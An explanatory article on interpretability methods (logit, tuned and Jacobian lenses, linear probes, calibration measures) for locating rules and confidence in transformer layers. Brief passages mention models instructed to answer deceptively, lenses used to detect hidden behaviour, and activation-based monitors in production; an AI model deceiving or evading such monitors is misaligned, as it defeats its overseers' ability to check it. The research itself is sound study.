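# Where transformer language models hold correct and incorrect rules, and where their confidence forms

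## What does it mean to locate a rule or a degree of confidence in a layer?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) that might come next. It computes these probabilities in a fixed number of steps, called layers. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers. Each layer passes a set of vectors to the next, and anyone with the model's weights can copy or overwrite those vectors while the model runs. Researchers do both to find out which layers produce a particular behaviour, and they report results such as "the rule is in layer 12" or "confidence forms late". Both phrases have several meanings, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

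### From a prompt to a probability

The correct next token after the prompt "3(x + 5) = 3x +" is 15. Someone who multiplies only the first term in the bracket writes 5. This example assumes that the model's vocabulary has a single token for each of these numbers, so one prediction gives the whole answer.

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position in the text can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. The computation starts from an embedding table, which supplies one vector per token; in Gemma 3 4B each vector has 2,560 entries. From then on the model keeps one running vector at every token position, the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it:

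h(l+1) = h(l) + change from layer l

Here h(l) is the vector that layer l receives, and h(1) is the embedding. (Some papers count layers from 0, which shifts their numbers by one.) After L layers the final state is a plain sum:

h(L+1) = h(1) + change from layer 1 + … + change from layer L

Each change has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention as the part that mostly moves and combines information across positions. For each position, attention computes a weight for every position it may draw on, then adds a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. In the example, the last position starts with only the embedding of the plus sign, so any information about the 3 or the 5 must reach it through attention. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the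 position's vector by a matrix, usually giving it many more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to its original size.

After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector at the final position. The unembedding matrix then turns this vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the token "15" has a logit of 5.4 and the token "5" has 4.0, then "15" is about four times as probable (e^1.4 ≈ 4.06).

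Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, a vector added by layer 5 is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. Finding the vector at layer 20 therefore does not show which layer added it. Direct logit attribution multiplies a single layer's change by the unembedding to identify the tokens whose logits it raises. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use this method to separate the component that writes an answer from the layer at which the answer becomes visible. The scale of the final normalisation depends on the whole sum, so the contributions add up correctly only if that scale is fixed at its value from the full run.

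To compare models of different sizes, researchers divide the layer number by the total number of layers to get a relative depth, but the same step can occur at different relative depths in different models. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied the last-position state from a prompt that a model translated well into one with the same content that it translated badly. The first layer at which this transferred the sentence's content was 17 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B (a relative depth of 0.50), 19 of 32 in Qwen3.5 9B (0.59) and 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.44).

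### Four claims about layer 12

Here, a rule is a procedure that gives an answer for every input of some form. The correct rule for expanding a bracket is a(b+c) = ab + ac. A false rule is a(b+c) = ab + c. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained small transformers on data that applied this and other errors consistently. The two rules give different answers unless a = 1 or c = 0, and only inputs on which they differ can show which rule a model follows.

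Even there, a single prompt is weak evidence, because 5 already appears in "3(x + 5)" and a state that favours 5 may reflect only copying of the last number. To show that the state reflects a rule, one has to vary a, b and c and check that the favoured answer changes as the rule requires.

Now suppose someone reports that the false rule is in layer 12. There are at least four things this could mean.

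| Claim | Meaning in the example | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| The label is decodable there | A simple classifier can tell from the state after layer 12 which rule the model will follow | Linear probe |
| The answer is readable there | The model's own unembedding, applied to that state, ranks 5 above 15 | Logit lens |
| The layer computes the answer | Layer 12 takes in information about the operands and adds a vector that favours 5 | Attribution of the layer's own change, with interventions on its inputs |
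| The output depends on the layer | Altering the activations at layer 12 moves the final answer away from 5 | Ablation or activation patching |

Later sections test these claims separately, because experiments have pulled them apart.

The easiest claim to establish about a layer is that something can be decoded from it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, since earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. A probe can also succeed at every layer, in which case its success does not single out any layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning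 through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports such a case in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images. The full probe performed at ceiling at every layer, while the effect of interventions centred on layer 5.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the difference between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and took a probe that predicts from the layer 20 activations whether a statement is true. They split the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's choice between True and False flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only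 to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12 percent and the probe-only features 8.5 percent, so the evidence that shared features have a larger effect is stronger than the evidence for how much larger it is.

A low probe score is also poor evidence that a layer plays no part in a prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision transformers that count objects, swapping some middle-layer tokens changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the same kind of token, but swapping it had no effect on the prediction.

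An answer may first become readable through the unembedding at a later layer than the one that computed it. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a fact whose token jumps from 100th place to first at layer 14, and they take this to suggest that layer 14 retrieves the fact. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the same jump would occur if earlier layers had already finished the answer and layer 14 only turned it into the directions that the unembedding reads.

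It is harder to show that layer 12 computes the answer, and few studies do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to name the operation they think a component performs, then derive what an intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged. In the bracket example, the last term under the false rule is c, so replacing information about c on its way into layer 12 should change what the layer adds, while replacing information about a should not. Under the correct rule the last term is ac, so either replacement should change what the layer adds.

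Interventions measure how much the output depends on a layer, and their results also need cautious wording. When researchers replace the whole residual-stream vector at layer 12, the new vector includes everything that earlier layers added to it. Qian and Scherrer write that their own curves identify what information is causally available at a state and "not necessarily where the underlying computation is performed". Small effects are also ambiguous. Hu and colleagues point to evidence that later components partly compensate when researchers remove attention heads. Nor does dependence identify the best layer to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing, which uses patching to find the states that carry a fact, did not usefully indicate which layer's weights to edit to alter that fact.

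Different methods sometimes agree on roughly where a behaviour is located. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies five methods to one behaviour, and four find components only in layers 17 to 35. The fifth, probing, also finds a group of MLPs in layers 8 to 11. The best single layer varies between methods, so a broad range of layers is a safer finding than a single layer.

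### Three kinds of confidence

"Confidence" also has several meanings. Next-token confidence describes only the output distribution, and is high when one token has most of the probability. A model that has learned only the false rule might put 0.98 on 5, which would give it high next-token confidence in a wrong answer. A correctness estimate is a signal inside the model that predicts whether the answer is right, regardless of the output distribution. Verbalised confidence is the level of confidence the model reports when asked, such as "90% sure". The model usually generates this report after the answer, at a later token position, so locating verbalised confidence requires specifying a position as well as a layer.

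The simplest measure of next-token confidence is the probability of the most likely token. Some of the probability may go to tokens that are not candidate answers, such as a space or the first word of an explanation. If 15 has probability 0.45, 5 has 0.15 and other tokens share the remaining 0.40, the raw confidence in 15 is 0.45, but counting only the two candidates raises it to 0.75. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes both versions for multiple-choice questions. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the mean probability of the answer's tokens for freely written answers, which can run to several tokens. Its multiple-choice experiments also use the share of repeated samples that give the same answer.

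The margin is the logit of one candidate minus the logit of its rival. If 15 has a logit of 5.4 and 5 has a logit of 4.0, the margin is 1.4. A negative margin would mean that 5 has the higher logit. Tiwari and colleagues use the same quantity for True and False. Its sign makes the margin the natural measure for competing rules, but it doesn't depend on the logits of any other tokens.

Entropy is calculated from the whole distribution. It is the sum of each token's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. It is measured in bits, and is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when two tokens share it equally. If 15 has 0.80 and 5 has 0.20, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If 15 has 0.40, 5 has 0.10 and five other tokens have 0.10 each, the entropy rises to 2.52 bits, although the margin between 15 and 5 is the same. Entropy also doesn't show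 whether the more likely answer is correct, since it is 0.72 bits even if the false answer has 0.80 and the correct one has 0.20.

Commitment depth is the earliest layer at which the lens's top token matches the model's final output and continues to match it at every later layer. Suppose that in an eight-layer model the top tokens after successive layers are x, x, 15, 5, 5, 15, 15, 15. The commitment depth is 6, a relative depth of 0.75. Layer 3 does not count, because the top token changes to 5 at layer 4. The measure depends only on which token ranks first, so the margin at layer 6 could be 0.1 and most of the final confidence could still come from layers 7 and 8. Commitment depth also depends on the lens, and it is calculated the same way whether the final answer is right or wrong.

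Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the rate at which it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 percent of them are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 26 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

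Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still not help anyone pick out the errors. The same model got 71 of its 100 answers right, so its ECE would be zero if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.71. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Constant confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every score doesn't change the AUROC but can make the ECE much worse.

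Verbalised confidence and token probability differ in real models. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares the two on a knowledge test in English and several African languages. In the African languages, the expected calibration error was 0.561 for verbalised confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated, but verbalised confidence was still worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Earlier comparisons disagree about which signal is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that changing how they are measured can reverse the result even when the answers stay the same.

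The confidence that small chat models state can be almost useless for judging whether their answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time when simply asked for a percentage, while the entropy of their output separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better. A probe of a model's internal activations can also be better calibrated than its stated confidence. For a model that forecasts news events, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.044 for a correctness probe at layer 21, compared with 0.093 for the probability that the model wrote down.

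Two kinds of confidence can be easiest to predict from the same layer and still be largely distinct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), linear probes on the last token before the answer explained 39 percent of the variance in verbal confidence and 58 percent of the variance in a calibrated confidence score. Both figures peaked at layer 37, and the probes still predicted each measure well after controlling for the other. Activations at the same token separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

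## What does the logit lens show, and when does it mislead?

The logit lens takes the steps that turn a model's last residual-stream vector into probabilities and applies them to a vector from an earlier layer:

lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l)))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. Vectors at every layer have the same number of entries, so the calculation always returns a probability for every token. It would do this even for a vector of random numbers, so researchers have to check separately whether the probabilities mean anything.

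The logit lens reading is the output the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. It is informative when those layers mostly strengthen an answer the vector already favours, but it can be badly wrong when they also change how the vector stores the answer.

### The first readings, in GPT-2

The logit lens comes from nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to the 48-layer version of GPT-2, with the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The top tokens were sometimes nonsense in the earliest layers, then became words of a plausible type, and then came closer to the final prediction. After the fragment "aut", one layer ranked "oreceptor" first, and later layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive". Later guesses were not always better. After "175", the top token changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continued with "billion". By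 the middle layers, the model's final top token was usually already ranked near the top.

The timing depended on the text. In one prompt the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared twice, and the second time GPT-2 only had to copy the last word. The lens ranked "plasma" low until the very last layers. nostalgebraist inferred that the model keeps the word somewhere and retrieves it late. The lens would show the same result if attention had moved the word to the last position much earlier, in a form that the unembedding does not decode as "plasma".

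GPT-2 keeps some trace of its input tokens, although early logit lens readings suggested that it discards them at once. After a single layer, those readings already looked more like the final prediction than like the input. Two commenters proposed measuring similarity to the input directly, and on that measure the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000.

Two features of transformers help explain why the lens works. Layers only add to the residual stream, so changing the basis (the directions that represent particular pieces of information) takes extra work. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Neither feature guarantees that the basis stays the same across layers. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, and the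 lens would then return nonsense.

### How a change of basis creates a false preference

A change of basis can make the logit lens produce nonsense, which is easy to notice, but it can also produce a clear, confident and wrong reading. An example with two tokens, two-entry vectors and no normalisation shows this.

Suppose the unembedding reads token A along (1, 0) and token B along (0, 1), so the logit of A is the vector's first entry and the logit of B is its second. A middle layer stores A as (1, 1) and B as (1, −1), but the later layers convert these into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the model's final answers are right.

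| The state means | Stored as | Logits of A and B | Logit lens | After the map | Corrected reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 50% A, 50% B | (1, 0) | 73% A |
| B | (1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 88% A, 12% B | (0, 1) | 73% B |

The logit lens shows no preference between A and B when the state means A, and a strong preference for A when the state means B. The map in the last two columns, which sends (x, y) to ((x + y)/2, (x − y)/2), corrects both readings.

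Strengthening the B state makes the logit lens's error worse, because it raises both the final probability of B and the probability the lens gives A. Doubling the state's strength produces the vector (2, −2), which the later layers convert into (0, 2). The final output then gives B 88 percent, while the logit lens gives A 98 percent.

Suppose B is the correct answer and A is the answer of a false rule. The state represents B all along, and the late layers only change its format. But a plot of the lens readings would show A leading in the middle layers and B overtaking it near the end. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the late layers suppress a false rule and that B becomes the model's answer only there. An apparent preference for the wrong answer can be an artefact of the lens, and in Llama-3 the logit lens does overestimate such preferences in the middle layers. A linear probe would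 avoid this error, because the sign of the second entry separates the two states perfectly.

### Failures in real models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens often failed on model families newer than GPT-2. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token rather than a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readings made little sense before layer 21 of 32, even with a variant of the lens that keeps the model's last layer.

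They also found a bias that is harder to spot in a single reading. If the lens is unbiased, each token's average probability over a large body of text is the same in the lens readings as in the model's final output. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the two-token example, with equal numbers of A and B states, A averages 69 percent in the lens readings and 50 percent in the final output, a bias of 0.11 bits. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, so the lens typically gave tokens that were likely in the final output too low a probability, by a factor of about 16 to 32. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, models of very different size from one family, differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

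Belrose and colleagues point out a problem with describing the readings as a belief that the model updates layer by layer. The tokens that a biased lens underrates in the middle layers gain probability later whatever the text is about, so its readings move in a predictable direction. Someone who revises a belief in response to evidence should not be able to tell in advance which way it will move.

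When two rules compete, a lens bias towards one of the two answers shifts the margin on every prompt. The bracket example is especially prone to this because, if a is a whole number above 1 and c is positive, the false answer c is always smaller than the correct answer ac. A lens biased towards small numbers would therefore seem to favour the false rule, whichever rule the model was following. Negative or fractional values of a would help to distinguish lens bias from a model that follows the false rule.

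### Subtracting one prompt from another

One remedy that takes little compute is to apply the lens to the difference between two prompts. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, subtracts the residual-stream vectors of two closely matched prompts and multiplies the result by the unembedding. The subtraction removes anything the two vectors share, including a constant bias. In Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), the ordinary lens gives common function words at intermediate layers for both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Applying the lens to the difference gives words such as "fried" and "crispy" from layer 8.

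The result depends heavily on how well the prompts match. When Tuomi compared a sentence about a novel with one about a lecture and both ended in "dull", the difference showed words for books and for lectures from the early layers. When one sentence ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", fragments of word endings such as "ers" and "ly" hid the topic until about layer 30. The result also depends on the predicted next word. "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan" are both likely to continue with "is", so that prediction cancels, and the difference at "Japan" shows vocabulary for places and for money. One token later, at "is", the predictions differ, and the difference shows names of cities and currencies.

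Subtracting one state from another does not correct for a change of basis. In the two-token example, the A state minus the B state is (0, 2), which the unembedding decodes as B. The top tokens can also differ between models. Tuomi found the same distinction in five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, but the average overlap between their top ten tokens was only 0.08. Such a list is evidence that one network treats two prompts differently, and a different list from a second network doesn't weaken that evidence.

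### The tuned lens

The map that repaired the two-token example was easy to find because the example specified what each state meant. For real models, Belrose and colleagues learn a map from data. Their tuned lens applies a matrix M and a constant vector b, different for each layer, before the usual unembedding:

tuned lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(M(l) · h(l) + b(l)))

The constant stands in for whatever the remaining layers add on average. The matrix corrects for changes in how layers store information. To fit them, the researchers run the model on ordinary text and minimise the KL divergence between the final output p and the lens reading q:

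loss = average over positions of Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over all tokens v

The model's weights stay fixed during training. The lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the true next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model doesn't use. Training starts from the plain logit lens and takes 250 steps, and a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on eight GPUs. The resulting readings are much closer to the final output and much less biased than those of the plain logit lens. A lens can also keep working after some further training of the model. One fitted on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, as one fitted on Vicuna itself.

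A trained map could succeed by relying on features that the model ignores, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal checks. For the first, they searched for the directions whose removal changes the lens reading most, then removed them from the model's state at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. For the second, they replaced part of the state with values from a different text and compared how the lens reading and the output changed. In Pythia 160M, the two changes were more similar in direction for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

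The choice of lens can change a conclusion about commitment depth. Belrose and colleagues tested whether Pythia 12B commits at later layers on examples it learned later in training. On a task of identifying duplicate questions, the correlation between commitment depth and learning time was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens on the same examples. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

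The readings can also vary for reasons unrelated to the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked models yes-or-no questions about images and recorded the tuned-lens logits of the two leading answers at every layer. Probes on these logits recovered much of the information about the image, including properties the question did not mention. Two groups of prompts may therefore produce different trajectories because their content differs, not because the model weighs the answers differently.

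### Why a trained lens can show the answer too early

The tuned lens can err in the opposite direction from the logit lens because it is trained to predict the final output using any information that helps. Suppose a middle layer has computed only that the answer is a colour, and on 70 percent of such prompts in the training text, the later layers produce "red" with near certainty. The lens minimises its loss by giving the average of the final outputs for these prompts, which assigns "red" a probability of about 70 percent. It therefore shows "red" before the model has computed that answer.

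*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, using a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying the planet Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" before "red", but only in the upper layers. In the paper's examples, the intermediate word sometimes appeared in the tuned-lens reading, but likely outputs crowded it out.

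Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's learned matrix did almost nothing in the first third of the network. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant b, which is the same for every input.

The causal checks do not rule out this kind of error. A direction that means "the answer is a colour" affects the model's output as well as the lens's, so it would pass both checks. They do not show whether the model has already chosen a particular colour at that layer.

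For a model that usually ends with the correct answer, a tuned lens may show that answer too early and hide a real preference for the wrong one partway through the layers. The logit lens may show such a preference where none exists. If both lenses show the wrong answer leading at the same layers, the finding is more credible than with either lens alone. If they disagree, the claim that the model preferred the wrong answer needs evidence from interventions.

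### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed a lens that isn't trained on the final output. It uses a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in an earlier vector would alter the final one. The entry in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final vector per unit of change in entry j of the earlier vector. In the two-token example, the later layers act linearly, so the Jacobian is the same for every state and equals the map that repaired the readings.

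Real layers are not linear, and the Jacobian differs from one prompt to the next. The researchers therefore take an average:

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) · h(l)))

They compute J(l) by backpropagation on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to the model's training data. In their main version for Sonnet 4.5, "final" means the vector just before the last layer, because including that layer can add noise to the readings. If J(l) is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

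The Jacobian lens is meant to show concepts that the model has available and could put into words. Its average includes all later positions, so a token can score highly when the model is likely to produce it several words from now. A reading is therefore not an estimate of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens predicts the next token worse than the tuned lens at every depth, and worse than the logit lens through most of the network, which makes it a poor tool for finding the layer where next-token confidence forms.

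The middle layers produce the most distinctive readings. In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through copying the word "crookedly", the readings moved from "arithmetic" at earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, they switched to the rest of "crookedly". The logit lens also showed "nine" and "seven" in mental arithmetic, but it did not show "arithmetic" in the earlier layers.

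Gurnee and colleagues use the term "workspace" for the layers between relative depths of about 0.38 and 0.92. The name comes from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain share information through a store of limited capacity. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers match the next token. Within the workspace, the same concepts tend to persist across neighbouring positions. About 25 token directions are active at a typical position, and they account for less than a tenth of the variance in the vector.

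This small part has a large effect on the model's answers. When the researchers prompted the model to think of an item from a category and then name it, swapping one item's direction for another's brought the new item into the top five outputs on 88 percent of trials. They also built directions for the same concepts without the lens and split each into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part succeeded on 59 percent of trials, although it held 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping the remainder succeeded on 5 percent.

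Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lower boundary of the band could still be an artefact, because an averaged Jacobian may fail to read layers so far from the output. Their experiment without the lens gives the boundary some support. They replaced a country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the weights. In early layers the state changed smoothly with the weights. From a relative depth of about 0.38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. For these inputs, the model settles on an interpretation at about the depth where the lens's output becomes readable, though the interpretation concerns the meaning of an input word, not the next token.

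### Does the Jacobian lens work better?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and one other lens on six sets of prompts that they built. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that is in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts better than the other two lenses on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them, word association and questions that need two steps of recall. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those of the other lenses. The researchers still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

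*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, reports that the main kinds of result held up in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. It attributes the lens's advantage over trained lenses to its use of very small changes to the vector. A trained lens's regression learns everything that tends to follow once a model represents basketball, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A tiny nudge in the basketball direction doesn't trigger most of that later processing, so its effect mostly reflects what the vector already contains.

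The reviewer is less sure that the correction for changing bases explains the gain. When Gurnee and colleagues limited the Jacobian to its effect on the current position, the lens scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the improvement seems to come from counting effects on later tokens. The scores may understate the correction's effect in earlier layers, because a concept counts as found if it appears at any layer. The reviewer also expects the lens to miss concepts and produce false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A reader commenting on the review reported that, as a detector of hidden behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B, the lens scored 0.746 on new data, while a method based on word frequencies in the transcript scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

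In a small independent test on GPT-2, the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens. It ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested in the 124-million-parameter version, and at 22 of 23 in the 355-million-parameter version. That next-token result is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the Jacobian lens weaker at predicting the next token. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, which is more surprising because its average includes effects on later positions.

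The Jacobian lens in that test was fitted on only 30 sequences, though a repeat with 150 gave essentially the same result. Gurnee and colleagues found that fitting it on as few as 10 prompts was enough to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5, but that may not hold for GPT-2. The choice of positions mattered more than the number of sequences. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did better everywhere. The test also did not look for intermediate concepts, which are the main use of the Jacobian lens. Still, it leaves a weak case for using the lens on small models, like those in the experiments that train transformers on contradictory rules.

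Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also trace some of the lens's errors to positions that contribute very noisy derivatives, since the original method gives every position equal weight. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each and learns a weight for each. In practice, this mostly removes the clusters that produce poor readings. In their tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the original. They present the work as preliminary.

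All these lenses return lists of single tokens, so a concept with no one-token name may appear only as a fragment or not at all. Other methods produce whole phrases. Patchscopes insert a state into a different prompt and have the model describe it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Anthropic was running monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text. Its interpretability team did not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

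## What does a linear probe show about a layer?

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a chosen label from one layer's activations. The label can be something no token expresses, such as "the model is about to apply the false rule". A lens can't show this directly because it shows only what the unembedding can turn into tokens. The probe's weights are learned from the researcher's examples rather than taken from the model, so a high score may reflect the examples, or the probe itself, more than the layer.

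### How to train one

Suppose a model expands some brackets correctly but multiplies only the first term in others. A researcher takes these steps to find where the model's state begins to predict which of the two it will do.

1. Choose a label. Here it is 1 if the model goes on to write ac and 0 if it writes c.
2. Choose a token position. The plus sign at the end of the prompt is the natural one, because the model predicts the answer from there.
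3. Run the model on a few thousand prompts with different values of a, b and c, and save the residual-stream vector at that position after every layer.
4. Fit a separate probe for each layer on some of the prompts, without changing the model's weights.
5. Score each probe on the remaining prompts and plot the score against depth.

For a yes-or-no label, step 4 is usually logistic regression:

p(label = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

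Fitting the probe means finding the weight vector w and the constant b that make the training labels most probable, often with a penalty on large weights. If the label is a number, researchers use linear regression and report R², the share of the label's variance that the predictions explain. In Gemma 3 4B, w has 2,560 entries, so a probe trained on fewer prompts than that can nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Only the score on held-out prompts is therefore informative.

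A simpler method averages the states for each label and uses the difference as w:

w = mean(h | label 1) − mean(h | label 0)

The difference of means and logistic regression can pick very different directions. Suppose the state is (s + n, n), where s is +1 or −1 depending on the label and n is large random noise. The difference of means is (2, 0). Projecting the state onto it gives a multiple of s + n, so the noise causes many classification mistakes. Logistic regression finds (1, −1), which cancels the noise and recovers s exactly. Changing the label moves the state only along the first axis, so the difference of means is the better guide to how the state moves with the label. Logistic regression is the better guide to how well a linear classifier could read the label from the state.

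Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term "probe" and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers they studied, a probe for the image's class was wrong 94 percent of the time after the first block of layers and 31 percent after the last. Later layers are computed entirely from earlier ones, so they cannot contain more information about the image. The rise in accuracy therefore shows information changing into a form that a linear classifier can read. In a transformer, probe accuracy at one position can also rise because attention brings in information from other positions.

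Even untrained layers can make a probe more accurate. In a small digit-recognition network, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error fell from 8 to 2 percent across layers whose weights were still random. Running the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model shows how much of the score does not come from the model's training.

### When the probe solves the task itself

A probe that can decode the inputs to a calculation may be able to combine them into the answer. If a and c are independent whole numbers from 2 to 9, all equally likely, a weighted sum of a and c explains 92 percent of the variance in ac. A regression probe could therefore predict the correct answer to the bracket problem with an R² of 0.92 from a layer that contains both numbers but has not multiplied them.

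*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) includes a check on whether probes do the arithmetic themselves. Its probes recovered the operands almost perfectly in early layers but predicted the true result accurately only in deeper ones. If the probes had been doing the arithmetic, they should have predicted the result accurately as soon as the operands were readable.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a more general check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. These labels don't follow grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

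selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

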